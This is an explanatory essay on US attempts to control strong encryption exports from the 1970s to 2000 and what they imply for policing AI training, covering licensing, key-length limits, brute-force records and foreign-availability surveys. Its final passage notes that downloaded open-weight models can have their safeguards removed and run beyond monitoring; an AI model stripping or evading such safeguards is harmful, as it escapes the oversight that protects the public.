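# Attempts to control strong encryption and what they imply for policing AI development

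## Encryption, AI training and the argument that links them

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone who holds the right key can read it. From the 1970s, the United States and its allies tried to limit the spread of encryption that their own agencies could not break. They required licences for exports and promoted products with built-in access for the state, but had mostly abandoned both policies by 2000. Governments and researchers now discuss limits on the training of powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models, and a common objection is that governments will end up abandoning these limits too.

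### Encryption, keys and copying

An encryption program uses a secret value, the key, to turn readable text, or plaintext, into ciphertext, which makes no sense to anyone without the key. The method need not be secret. In *New Directions in Cryptography*, Diffie and Hellman (1976) assumed that an opponent always knows the general system, because he can learn it by studying a device. The designer therefore has to ensure that encrypting and decrypting take little computation for people who have the key, and that reading the message without it takes too much computation to be worth attempting.

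The simplest way to break encryption is to try every key. Each bit added to a key doubles the number of possible keys, which doubles the time needed to try them all. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, estimate that a 1992 personal computer could crack one in about a month. A 56-bit key has 2^16, or about 65,000, times as many values, so the same machine would have needed more than five thousand years. Faster computers cut these times. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), seven cryptographers and computer scientists, warned that equipment available in late 1995 already made such attacks fast against systems that users had considered adequate for several years. Encryption counts as strong if the state concerned cannot break it by any practical method, including trying every key. The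 same cipher can therefore be strong against one country's police and weak against another's intelligence service.

With older ciphers, sender and receiver needed the same key, so they had to exchange it in advance by a safe route such as a courier. Each pair of people also needed its own key, so n people who might all want to talk privately needed (n² − n)/2 keys, or 499,500 for a thousand people. Diffie and Hellman proposed public-key cryptography to solve this problem. Each person has two linked keys, one for encrypting and one for decrypting, and nobody can feasibly work out the decrypting key from the encrypting key. The owner can therefore publish the encrypting key in a directory, and strangers can use it to send messages that only the owner can read. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study by the National Research Council, an American advisory body,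 lists other uses that matter to banks and merchants. Cryptography can reveal that someone has altered a file, confirm who is at the other end of a connection, and stop a signatory from later denying a signature.

Diffie and Hellman had in mind encryption systems that a programmer could write in a few hundred lines of code. Designing a sound cipher takes skill, but a working program is a small file that is easy to copy and send, and an ordinary computer can run it. Because the security lies in the key, publishing the whole program does not weaken it.

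### From a government field to a public one

For about three decades after the Second World War, cryptography was almost entirely a military technology. Governments were the best customers of the few companies that made encryption equipment, according to Diffie and Landau. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) dates the end of the government monopoly to 1976, when Diffie and Hellman showed how businesses and individuals could communicate securely over modern networks.

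Demand for encryption had been growing outside government. Cheap digital hardware had made good encryption affordable in cash dispensers and computer terminals, and computers exchanging data needed a way to identify each other, since they could not recognise voices as people on the telephone can. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher with a 56-bit key, came out of work by Horst Feistel and others at IBM. The US government adopted it in 1977 for its sensitive but unclassified information. DES and public-key cryptography prompted many papers, books and conferences.

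The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, wanted legal power over this research, of the kind that the Department of Energy claimed over atomic secrets. It hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend restraints. The committee proposed only that authors voluntarily send their papers to the agency for an opinion. Officials could not control the research, as Diffie and Landau tell it, but they could still influence which products reached the market, and they used export licences to do so. (Both authors worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker with a commercial interest in freer exports.)

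The NSA had a great deal to lose. Intercepted messages had helped the US Navy win the Battle of Midway in 1942, and in 1945 they had shown American diplomats the positions of nearly every country negotiating the United Nations charter. *Needs for Access to Encrypted Information*, a chapter of the National Research Council's study, gives both examples and describes the American signals intelligence operation of the 1990s as the largest in the world.

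Widespread encryption can greatly hamper interception even when an agency is able to crack any single message. Diffie and Landau explain that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to decide whether to record a passing message. When few people encrypt, the encryption itself marks a message as interesting. Once many people do, the equipment can no longer pick out the messages that matter, and even weakly encrypted traffic fills the interceptors' disks.

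Police forces worried more narrowly about suspects they already had legal authority to watch. American judges approved only about 1,000 wiretap orders a year in the mid-1990s, each covering some 2,500 conversations, and investigators seized records far more often than they tapped telephones. The National Research Council's committee therefore thought encrypted files were arguably a much larger threat to police work than encrypted calls.

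Louis Freeh, the director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), told the Senate Judiciary Committee that uncrackable encryption would let drug lords, spies and terrorists plan their crimes with impunity (*Encryption Statement of Louis J. Freeh*, 1997). Encryption had frustrated only 12 court-authorised interceptions in 1996, up from 5 in 1995. Over three years, the share of the FBI's computer-related cases that involved encryption or passwords had risen from 2 to 7 per cent. Some of his critics said it was too late to control strong encryption. Freeh replied that no one expected to keep every criminal from using it. He wanted the standard products, used by most people, to leave a spare key with a trusted third party, from whom the police could obtain it under legal process.

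The main events of the dispute were these:

- 1976: Diffie and Hellman publish the idea of public-key cryptography.
- 1977: The US government adopts DES as a federal standard.
- 1991: Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, releases Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program.
- 1992: The NSA, the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security agree on quick export approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits.
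- 1993: The White House proposes the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones whose keys the government would store.
- 1996: President Clinton moves most commercial encryption off the list of munitions.
- 1999: The White House announces an end to nearly all limits on the export of retail encryption products.
- 2000: The Commerce Department issues the revised rules.

### What AI training takes and what it leaves behind

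An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights. The developer's computers repeatedly run the model on examples, measure the error in its predictions and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it.

*The LLM Mirage* (2026), a critique of AI rules based on computing power, traces a model's performance to data, algorithms and compute, which the policy scholar Ben Buchanan called the "AI triad". Data are the text, images and other examples a model learns from, algorithms are the methods for learning from them, and compute is the calculation the chips perform. Developers can trade these off to some degree. A better algorithm gets more out of the same chips, and a fixed amount of compute has a best balance between the number of weights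 and the quantity of training text.

Compute is the physically large input to AI development. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) treats a cluster of 100,000 AI chips as the normal unit for the most advanced work in 2026. Such a cluster costs three to five billion dollars and draws roughly 130 to 180 megawatts. The paper also cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the hardware and energy cost of a leading model's final training run has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020. Research staff account for a quarter to a half of development costs.

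Regulators can also count training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, often written FLOP. A compute threshold is an amount above which a rule applies. For example, in January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations under export control. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect.

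Training produces a file of weights. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. At one byte per weight they would occupy 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Moonshot planned to release them all, which makes Kimi K3 an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Running a model of that size needs far more computing power than an encryption program ever did, but far less than Moonshot needed to train it.

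### Hidden training

Clandestine training is AI training that a developer hides from an authority that would forbid it or require the developer to report it.

A private developer trying to hide AI training from the government of the country where it works might buy chips through several front companies, rent computing power under a false name, or leave a training run out of its reports. The government can respond with ordinary law enforcement. It can search buildings, question employees, demand records from chip sellers and electricity suppliers, and prosecute.

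A government running a secret AI project can classify the site, supply the power, order the staff to keep silent and turn inspectors away at the border. Policing the project then falls to a rival state or an international body, which has no police in that country and must rely on means such as espionage, inspections the state has agreed to, or control over the supply of chips. To limit what rogue actors can build, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, on the grounds that compute is a core determinant of what AI can do. Some cases would fall between a state project and a private one, such as a company project that the government knows about but chooses not to investigate.

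Fears about encryption divided in much the same way. Police worried about people in their own jurisdiction, whom a judge could order them to watch, while signals intelligence agencies worried mostly about foreigners whom no American court could command.

### The argument from encryption to AI

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) pointed to several similarities between AI and cryptography. Both run on general-purpose hardware, consist of algorithms rather than physical objects, have a very wide range of legitimate uses, and can protect as well as harm. They thought these similarities might lead governments to apply the controls once used on cryptography to AI, and they advised avoiding that path or taking it very cautiously. In the same appendix, they raised the possibility of monitoring computing hardware, much as inspectors monitor fissile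 material.

More recent writers put it more bluntly. Woodward and Rogoyski state that the encryption controls failed. The usual lesson, as they report it, is that export controls struggle against software that people can copy at almost no cost, and they add that open-weight models raise the same problem in a new form. An opinion article, ISACA's *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability*, published by a professional association for information security and audit, contends that governments cannot put export controls on mathematics, especially when researchers publish their work and competitors rebuild the capability independently. Set out in steps, the argument is:

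1. The controls on strong encryption failed.
2. They failed because strong encryption was cheap, easy to copy, available from foreign suppliers and wanted by lawful users.
3. AI training is like this, or will become so.
4. Therefore attempts to police AI training will fail.

Whether premise 1 is true depends on what the controls were for. Keeping strong encryption from every capable adversary is much harder than keeping it out of the products most people buy, and Freeh, for one, said he wanted only the latter.

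The argument depends on premise 2, which is a claim about causes. If encryption controls collapsed for some unrelated reason, such as a change of political mood, we could infer little about the fate of AI controls from AI's resemblance to encryption on these four points. In export law, the premise's third condition is called foreign availability, which means that a comparable product is available from suppliers the controlling state cannot regulate.

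In the passage on encryption, Woodward and Rogoyski have finished models in mind, whose weights are already as easy to copy as any other file. The argument as stated is about training new models, so a defender of premise 3 must either show that training is cheap and dispersed now or predict that it will be. Defenders can support the prediction by pointing to progress in algorithms. According to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), gains in AI depend less and less on raw computing power alone, because developers are finding more efficient algorithms and better ways to design and run their models. If the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling, training a dangerous model might one day take no more equipment than a small firm could buy without attracting notice.

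The conclusion also varies in strength. The strongest version is that nobody determined to train a forbidden model can be stopped or even much delayed. A 2026 article in Just Security, an online journal on law and national security, makes a milder claim. It argues that export controls may gain time and complicate a rival's path to the most advanced AI, but cannot determine who leads once open-weight releases and developer networks have spread innovation around the world. A government that wanted only a few years' delay could accept this milder claim and still think the policing worthwhile.

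## Export licensing of encryption

In 1954 the US government put cryptographic equipment on its munitions list, a list of weapons that cannot be exported without the State Department's permission. Civilian encryption stayed on the list until the end of 1996, and by then the entry also covered office software and web browsers. No law restricted the encryption Americans could buy or use at home, so the government's control over commercial encryption depended on its power to refuse exports.

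### Pressure on researchers in the 1970s

The munitions rules covered weapons and "technical data" about them. Officials counted the description of a cipher as technical data, so explaining a new cipher to an audience that included foreigners might be exporting arms. In the late 1970s, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), an NSA employee relied on this reading to warn the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body, that a conference talk by Stanford researchers, including Hellman, could break the export laws. The employee was acting unofficially. The researchers consulted the university's lawyers and the talk went ahead. The NSA also imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, but the order did not last.

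The NSA's legal position was weak. Its director, Admiral Bobby Inman, took the unusual step of complaining in public that the government had too little power over private cryptology (Foley, *Regulating Contested Reality*, 2019). By 1980 the Justice Department had concluded that the munitions rules were unconstitutional when applied to publications. A February 1980 newsletter from the State Department's munitions office, reprinted in part in the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), set out the authority the office still claimed. It exempted general mathematics and basic theory, but speakers still needed approval before disclosing algorithms with an advanced cryptologic use to foreign nationals, even at an academic meeting.

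The NSA had more success with the voluntary review of papers proposed by the American Council on Education's committee. The review began in 1980 as a two-year experiment, and authors had submitted 25 papers by 1982. It was still running in 1996, and the agency had asked for only a few changes by then. The National Research Council saw no lasting chilling effect on academic work. Also in 1980, the NSA offered to take over the National Science Foundation's funding of unclassified cryptography, which would have let it review every proposal for secrecy, but the White House decided that both agencies should go on funding the field.

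### Getting permission to export

For products, the law gave officials much more to work with. Until 1983 every export of cryptography needed its own State Department licence. The department then loosened the system in stages, and by the mid-1990s a firm that wanted to sell an encryption product abroad went through roughly these steps:

1. The firm registered with the State Department's Office of Defense Trade Controls. Makers of cryptographic software had to do this even if they never planned to export.
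2. It discussed the design with the NSA. The agency was willing to talk from an early stage, but it would not promise a licence for a product that did not yet exist.
3. It chose what to ask for. A munitions licence covered particular foreign buyers and stated uses. The firm could instead request a ruling, called commodity jurisdiction, that the product belonged on the Commerce Department's list of goods with both civilian and military uses.
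4. The State Department decided, using the NSA's advice on national security and its own judgement of foreign policy. It had no deadline, did not have to explain a refusal, and answered to no court.
5. The exporter wrote the licence's conditions, such as a ban on resale to another country, into the contract with the buyer. An exporter who made no reasonable effort to enforce them risked criminal and civil penalties.

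A ruling that put a product on the Commerce list was valuable because the government then reviewed the product once and generally let the firm sell it without further permission. The State Department usually moved only the compiled program, which users cannot easily alter, to that list. It kept the source code, which programmers read and edit, under the munitions rules.

Officials and vendors disagreed about how often the government refused export licenses. Officials told the National Research Council that they approved nearly all applications, within days or a few weeks. Vendors replied that they learned in preliminary talks which products would fail and never applied for those. Both accounts can be true, because when negotiation comes before the application, statistics on applications leave out most of the refusals and waiting. One company was told that permission to use its own software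 with its own foreign offices would be a formality, but was still waiting more than a year later. Sometimes the objection had nothing to do with codebreaking. When an American bank wanted encryption for its branch in China, the State Department held up the export over China's human rights record, and a Swiss firm got the contract.

The government also claimed control over some products that contained no encryption. If a program had a "socket" into which a user could plug an encryption module, the State Department and the NSA treated it as a munition, although the regulations did not mention such products. Vendors knew this and generally did not challenge it.

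Officials applied looser rules to some products and customers. Products built only for banking and money transfers could use keys of any length, because the security authorities accepted that the world's financial system deserved strong protection. Products that only checked passwords or detected altered files went to the Commerce list automatically. Products for use in Canada generally needed no licence. Foreign subsidiaries of American companies could usually get licences for keys longer than 40 bits, but this practice was unwritten, so vendors often could not tell in advance whether a particular customer was American enough to qualify.

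### What counted as an export

Posting a disk of encryption software to a foreign address counted as an export. For years, carrying a laptop with such software on a business trip abroad also counted, and the traveller needed a temporary export licence. The government promised an exemption for personal use in February 1994 and issued it two years later. Under the exemption, travellers had to keep the product with them or locked in a hotel room or safe, and keep records of each trip for five years.

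Uploading a program to an American website was harder to classify, since the person who uploaded it might never deal with a foreigner. The National Research Council found no formal document that settled whether the upload or a later download was the export. It did find a March 1994 State Department letter to a private lawyer, which was not binding, even on the department. The letter appeared to allow posting if the host computer accepted connections only from the United States and Canada, or if the program sat in a directory whose name changed every few minutes, with a public notice giving the current name and restricting use to those two countries.

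The Commerce Department defined exports more fully when it took over encryption licensing at the end of 1996. Its rule, *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), treated posting encryption software on a site that people abroad could reach as an export, unless the person posting it took adequate precautions. These included checking that each requesting computer was in the United States and making each user acknowledge the export rules. The rules covered source code on a disk but not the same code printed in a book.

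Academics did not know whether they could lawfully teach cryptography to foreign graduate students or discuss it in front of a foreign colleague. The 1996 rule exempted instruction in a university's listed courses, but the exemption did not cover encryption software. Officials rarely enforced the earlier rules on technical data, so few teachers faced consequences, though the National Research Council thought that such vague rules might put people in jeopardy without their knowing.

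### The 40-bit limit

Vendors of mass-market software could not wait for a separate decision on each product and buyer. In 1992 the government and the Software Publishers Association, a trade body, agreed to move a product to the Commerce list if it met a simple test. The product had to use RC2 or RC4, two ciphers from RSA Data Security, with a 40-bit key. It also had to prevent users from changing the cipher or running the two in succession on the same data. To check the programming, the State Department sent the vendor a sample text and a key, and the vendor returned the encrypted result, which the department compared with the correct answer. Products that met such limits became known as export-grade encryption.

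The National Research Council's committee found no specific analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. A key of *k* bits has 2^*k* possible values, so a machine that tests *r* keys a second needs 2^*k*/*r* seconds to try them all, and on average half that time to find the right one. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys. DES uses 56-bit keys, of which there are about 72 quadrillion, or 65,536 times as many.

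In 1995, outsiders began to measure *r* in public. Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, decrypted a record of an order sent to Netscape's online shop. He used about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers, and found the key in eight days after searching slightly more than half of the 1.1 trillion possibilities, a rate of about 800,000 keys a second. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology matched that speed with one graphics computer costing $83,000.

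A year later RSA Data Security held a public contest to break ciphers with keys of several lengths. Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke the 40-bit cipher in under three and a half hours with about 250 idle university machines. Stewart (1997), writing on a cryptography mailing list, worked out from the announced figures that Goldberg had needed to try only about a third of the keys. Clayton, at Cambridge, puts the search speed at about 28 million keys a second. A much larger search in early 1998 found a 56-bit DES key. The University of Hong Kong's *Brute Force Attacks on DES* records that 50,000 processors on the Internet covered about 85 per cent of the keys in 40 days.

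The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil liberties group, then built a machine to search for DES keys. The group wanted to disprove officials' claim that breaking one DES message would take months on networks costing millions of dollars. Rambus' *Record Breaking DES Key Search Completed* describes the hardware. Six recycled computer cabinets held more than 1,800 custom chips, each with 24 search units, all controlled by an ordinary PC. Each unit tried its own range of keys on a fragment of the message and discarded any key whose result could not be part of a readable text. The PC then tested the remaining keys more strictly. In July 1998 the machine found a contest key after 56 hours at 88 billion keys a second, by the EFF's count, so it had tried about a quarter of the possible keys. It had cost less than $250,000 and taken less than a year to build.

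The next January the same machine worked with nearly 100,000 PCs. According to EFF's *Cracking DES*, together they tested 245 billion keys a second and won another contest in 22 hours and 15 minutes. The table applies the formula to each of these speeds.

| Search | Equipment | Keys per second | Time for all 40-bit keys | Time for all 56-bit keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1995 | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | 800,000 | 16 days | 2,900 years |
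| January 1996 | One $83,000 computer | 830,000 | 15 days | 2,800 years |
| January 1997 | About 250 university machines | 28 million | 11 hours | 82 years |
| Early 1998 | 50,000 processors on the Internet | 18 billion | 1 minute | 47 days |
| July 1998 | Purpose-built machine, under $250,000 | 88 billion | 12 seconds | 9.5 days |
| January 1999 | The same machine and nearly 100,000 PCs | 245 billion | 4 seconds | 3.4 days |

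The comparison is rough, since ciphers differ in how long each key takes to test and chips built for DES cannot search for RC4 keys, but only the order of magnitude matters here. Three years after the government settled on 40 bits, one researcher with borrowed workstations could break the encryption it permitted. From the start of 1997, firms could also export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop versions with a spare key for the police. The EFF, a non-profit group, broke 56-bit encryption before the two years were up. Its machine took under five days a key on average, so it could have recovered about 230 keys in three years at roughly $1,100 each, excluding power and staff. Most of the budget had gone on design, so a second machine would have cost less.

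By contrast, the same machine would have needed about 10^20 years to try every 128-bit key. Cryptographers had recommended much shorter keys. Blaze and colleagues, hired by an association of software companies, advised at least 75 bits for data in use then and at least 90 bits for new systems whose data had to stay safe for twenty years, according to IEEE's *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security* (1996), a notice of their report. At 88 billion keys a second, trying every 75-bit key would take more than 13,000 years.

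The effect of a fixed technical threshold changes as technology improves. The National Research Council's committee advised making 56-bit DES products easy to export and then, as the trade news service Tech Monitor reported, raising the threshold from time to time. Faster computers made a 40-bit limit harsher every year, because the products firms could lawfully sell protected buyers less. Compute thresholds for AI have the same weakness, but they become looser over time, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same amount of training compute.

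### The move to the Commerce Department

President Clinton signed Executive Order 13026 on 15 November 1996. On 30 December, the Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) transferred export licensing of encryption to the Commerce Department, except for items designed or adapted for military use.

Exporters had reason to want encryption on the Commerce list. For ordinary goods on that list, officials had to decide within 120 days, could refuse only on specific grounds, and had to consider foreign availability. A judge could review the decision. The order withheld much of this from encryption. The president declared that exports could harm national security even where comparable products were available abroad, and that neither the public nor the courts could examine foreign availability without exposing secrets. The rule also removed encryption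 software from the general exemption for published material, and it removed encryption from the exemption that normally covered foreign products with only a small share of American parts.

Under the new rule, a firm needed a licence for every destination but Canada, and the Department of Commerce told exporters to allow 40 days. Mass-market software with 40-bit keys could be released from these controls after a single review, which might take seven days. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, gained a role in reviewing applications. The Commerce Department said the transfer maintained "a continuity of controls" and was not a new restriction. Encryption was no longer formally classed as a weapon, but officials still judged each application to export a strong product individually.

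### CoCom and Wassenaar

Other Western governments had their own export controls. From the early Cold War they coordinated these controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), whose members agreed on lists of goods, including encryption, to withhold from the Soviet bloc. Each government then issued licences under its own law. CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet bloc had collapsed.

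The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996, with Russia among the members. Members agreed on common control lists and reported some of their exports to one another, but unlike CoCom's members, they could not veto one another's sales. The American rule of December 1996 required some exporters to report quantities and destinations twice a year, partly so that the United States could meet its reporting duties under the arrangement. In December 1998 the members agreed to exempt from control encryption with keys of up to 56 bits, and mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits.

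Neither body made national rules equally strict. The National Research Council noted in 1996 that it was harder to export encryption from the United States to Britain than from Britain to the United States. It added that in a business like software, which needs little capital, a competitor could emerge if just one country had weak controls.

### One weak version for everyone

Large software companies obeyed the rules because they had reputations to protect, assets within reach of American courts, and later products that would need approval. About half the sales of American information technology vendors were to foreign customers. Some firms would talk to the National Research Council's committee only in confidence, because they feared that criticism would hurt their next license application. An author who gave a program away had far less at stake. The council rated free software as less vulnerable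 to legal constraints than commercial software, but also less likely to reach a wide public.

Writing a strong and a weak version of a product cost little, but marketing, manufacturing, supporting and updating both for years cost much more. Vendors needed to expect large extra sales at home to justify this, so many designed everything to the weaker export standard. Netscape sold a boxed version of its browser in North America with keys of up to 128 bits, but the free version on the Internet had to meet the export limit because foreigners could download it. Americans mostly used the weaker version because downloading it was more convenient. Microsoft shipped one of its Windows systems worldwide with a 40-bit module, which American users had to replace themselves if they wanted stronger encryption.

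Other firms dropped encryption. One told the committee that it had removed every cryptographic function from a product, including password checks that the law would have let it export freely. Sites that distributed Kerberos, a program for confirming users' identities on a network, removed the encryption code because they feared the export rules, although encrypting messages was only a secondary feature. Small companies without export lawyers were the most likely to leave encryption out from the start.

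In this way export controls also weakened encryption within the United States, which Congress had never voted to do. The FBI saw a benefit in this, and told the committee in written evidence in December 1995 that the controls might well have slowed the spread of encryption products sold in the country. The weak versions sold abroad also exposed American companies to theft, since thieves could intercept their secrets in traffic with foreign partners.

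### Denial, delay and defaults

A licensing rule can serve at least three aims, and evidence that it fails at one may not show whether it fails at the others. The most ambitious aim is denial, or keeping the target from ever obtaining the product. Export licences could not achieve this against a major power. Such states built their own ciphers, some of them unbreakable in practice, so American rules on American products did not affect them.

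Delaying the spread of strong encryption is easier than preventing it. Senior intelligence officials told the National Research Council's committee that their ability to read foreign communications would shrink in the long run whatever they did. They still wanted to slow the spread, because each extra year of readable traffic was useful to them even if the controls eventually failed.

The third aim is to shape the product that people use by default, when they make no special effort. Every firm that sought a licence had to show the government how its product worked, and many changed the product to get one. This aim also explains decisions that look foolish if the goal was to keep encryption out of foreign hands. When the Justice Department investigated Philip Zimmermann over the spread of PGP, critics pointed out that foreigners already had copies. The National Research Council explained the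 official reasoning that two copies of a good program abroad threatened nobody, but 20 million might.

That reasoning works for harms that grow with the number of users. An intelligence agency can tolerate losing a few careful targets if most traffic stays readable. AI training differs if a single hidden project could produce a model capable of serious harm. A licensing authority could then influence what every large company trains and still fail, so it would have to aim to prevent such projects, or to delay them long enough for defences to improve.

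## Foreign availability of encryption and of AI models

American officials could refuse an export licence, but they could not stop a German or Israeli company from selling the same kind of product. In 1993 the American software industry began counting foreign encryption products to show that the controls achieved nothing. Critics of limits on AI can now make a similar point about Chinese companies, which publish models that are nearly as good as the best American ones.

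### Availability, smuggling and invention

A foreign product counts as foreign availability only if the people targeted by the controls can buy or download it, and it serves their purpose about as well as the restricted product would.

Strong encryption also reaches foreigners when smugglers take controlled products out of the country. Walker (1993), president of the computer security company Trusted Information Systems, told a House subcommittee that foreigners could easily get pirated copies of American encryption software, which were sent by modem or carried in a suitcase. A government can reduce smuggling by prosecuting smugglers or making exporters check their customers. But when a German company sells a program written in Germany to a Swiss bank, it breaks no American law, and the United States can only try to persuade the German government to impose controls too.

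A foreign government may invent a strong cipher and keep it for its own messages, as the major powers did. No bank or drug dealer could buy such a cipher, so it did not compete with anything American companies wanted to export.

Walker's company showed that published research can reach the market quickly. It wrote an email encryption program from specifications that an international team of researchers had developed for the Internet. Because the program used DES, the company could not sell it even to the British Ministry of Defence. Its British subsidiary therefore hired British scientists to write a new version from the same specifications, using ciphers already available in Britain. Walker believed the company could legally import the British version and sell it in the United States.

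Officials wanted a stricter test than availability. In July 1993 a government representative told a federal advisory board that the administration also needed to know how foreign products affected the market. Walker objected that the Commerce Department, in similar cases, asked only for proof that a foreign product existed. The president's 1996 order settled the matter for encryption by letting officials refuse exports regardless of what was sold abroad.

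### Counting the products

Researchers working for the Software Publishers Association began the industry's survey of encryption products in May 1993. They collected product literature, trade articles and tips from the Internet, and telephoned vendors when the technical details were unclear. They left out voice and fax encryption. The association's *SPA Renews Call for Liberalizing Export Controls* (1993), a June press release, gave a preliminary count of 143 foreign products and 133 American ones. The researchers had examined 80 of the foreign products and found that 48 used DES, which American firms could export only in rare circumstances. They had not yet investigated the other 63.

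By October the team had found 264 foreign products, 123 of them using DES, and American products again outnumbered them, at 288. The foreign market cannot have grown by 85 per cent in four months, so most of the increase must have come from more searching. To check that the foreign products were for sale, the team ordered file encryption programs from companies in Israel, Britain, Denmark, Germany and Russia, and all of them arrived within days.

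Walker's company maintained the database until the end of 1997. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson et al., 1999) describes an update carried out at George Washington University using mailing lists, buyers' guides and web searches. In three weeks the researchers added 149 foreign products, bringing the total to 805. At least 167 of the 805 offered ciphers with longer keys than DES, which a purpose-built machine could break by then. The lead researcher and the project's subcontractor had both worked on the earlier database, so the 1993 and 1999 figures do not independently confirm each other.

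Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar compiled a new list of products from scratch for *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (2016). Readers of Schneier's security blog and newsletter helped them reach about 600 products, and they found the rest through Wikipedia, app stores and code-sharing sites. They could not assign a country to about 15 of the 865 products.

| Count | Foreign products | Foreign countries | American products |
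|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | 143 | 18 | 133 |
| October 1993 | 264 | 21 | 288 |
| December 1997 | 656 | 29 | 963 |
| May 1999 | 805 | 35 | Not recounted |
| February 2016 | 546 | 54 | 304 |

The number of foreign encryption products fell between 1999 and 2016, although far more people understood cryptography by then. Schneier and colleagues attribute this to the Internet, which let buyers download a program from anywhere, so the world needed fewer programs. Hardly any of the 1999 products had survived to 2016. Some projects could also change country at will. When the anonymous developers of the disk encryption program TrueCrypt abandoned it in 2014, programmers in France, Germany and Tanzania carried on with their own versions.

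### What a count leaves out

Most of the people who counted foreign encryption products had an interest in the result. The Software Publishers Association represented companies that wanted to export, and Walker's company sold encryption. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that campaigned against the controls, paid part of the cost of the 1999 survey, and one of the survey's authors worked for Network Associates, a security software company. The 2016 survey was the exception, since Schneier compiled it as part of a fellowship at Harvard (Grauer, 2016, *Strong Crypto Is Widely Available Outside The US*), though he and his co-authors used the results to argue against mandatory backdoors.

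The government's evidence came from interested parties too. The Commerce Department and the NSA published a joint study in January 1996. According to a summary by Hoffman and colleagues, it concluded that American companies still dominated the world software market and that some foreign products were less secure than their labels claimed. A paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes a Commerce Department statement that "on the whole, American encryption is superior". The department relied on a classified survey of 28 products, and censors had blacked out the analysis of the foreign ones in the public copies, so nobody outside the government could check it.

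The surveys did little to establish the quality of foreign encryption products. Schneier and colleagues judged it from marketing material. The 1999 team had bought or downloaded a number of foreign products over the years and considered them as good as American ones on average, with poor products on both sides. A label that names DES identifies the cipher but doesn't show whether the program uses it securely. If the program picks its keys in a predictable way, an eavesdropper can try only the likely keys instead of all 72 quadrillion.

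In an interview with Jarvis and Martin in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel from 1992 to 1994, recalled that the agency expected any small company that wrote its own encryption program to make errors that codebreakers could exploit. Jim Bidzos, who ran RSA Data Security and fought the controls, said that some officials had thought this way. If they were right, the industry's total included many products whose encryption the NSA could break. The agency could hardly prove this in public, because naming a flawed product would have prompted its maker to fix it.

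The counts also did not measure how many people used each product. PGP was on every list of foreign alternatives, yet people on both sides of the dispute told Jarvis and Martin that it was too difficult for ordinary users. Walker himself put the American share of the world market for packaged software at 75 per cent.

### Whether foreign products defeated the controls

Industry argued that a customer who cannot buy strong encryption from an American company will buy it from a foreign one, so the eavesdropper faces strong encryption anyway and the American company loses the sale. Customers buy whole systems, so the company often loses more than the encryption sale. Walker described a computer company that had lost two Western European sales, worth about $80 million together, because the encryption in its systems was not exportable.

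Foreign companies used American export controls in their advertising. James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, recalls that foreign makers of both satellites and encryption described their products as "ITAR-free", after the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the American munitions rules. Hoffman and colleagues collected examples from company websites. Data Fellows in Finland told customers that its European products were outside the rules. JCP, a British company, called American export versions "crippled", and Cybernetica in Estonia promised long keys and no back doors. Companies were still blaming the munitions rules in their 1999 advertisements, more than two years after most commercial encryption had moved to the Commerce Department's list.

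Some of these companies won significant business. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, offered banks stronger encryption than Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers did. According to a presidential advisory panel's report, reprinted by Hoffman and colleagues, Brokat had half of the European market for Internet banking software by 1998. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue.

Officials could reply that most customers do not switch. Schneier and colleagues partly agree. They think smart criminals would easily replace a backdoored product with a foreign one, while people unconcerned about surveillance would keep using the popular American products. They see this as an objection to backdoors, since the burden falls on the innocent, but for an intelligence agency that wanted most of the world's traffic to stay readable, it was a reason to keep the controls.

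Foreign availability had therefore made the controls unable to deny DES to a careful buyer by October 1993, when anyone willing to order a DES program from abroad could have one within days. The controls still influenced what most people used, because American companies still supplied the browsers and office programs. That influence lasted only as long as customers did not care much about encryption, and it weakened as banks, which cared a great deal, moved their business onto the Internet.

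### How far behind open-weight models are

An open-weight model is the nearest AI equivalent of a foreign encryption program. Britain's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards and run it where nobody can monitor or withdraw it.

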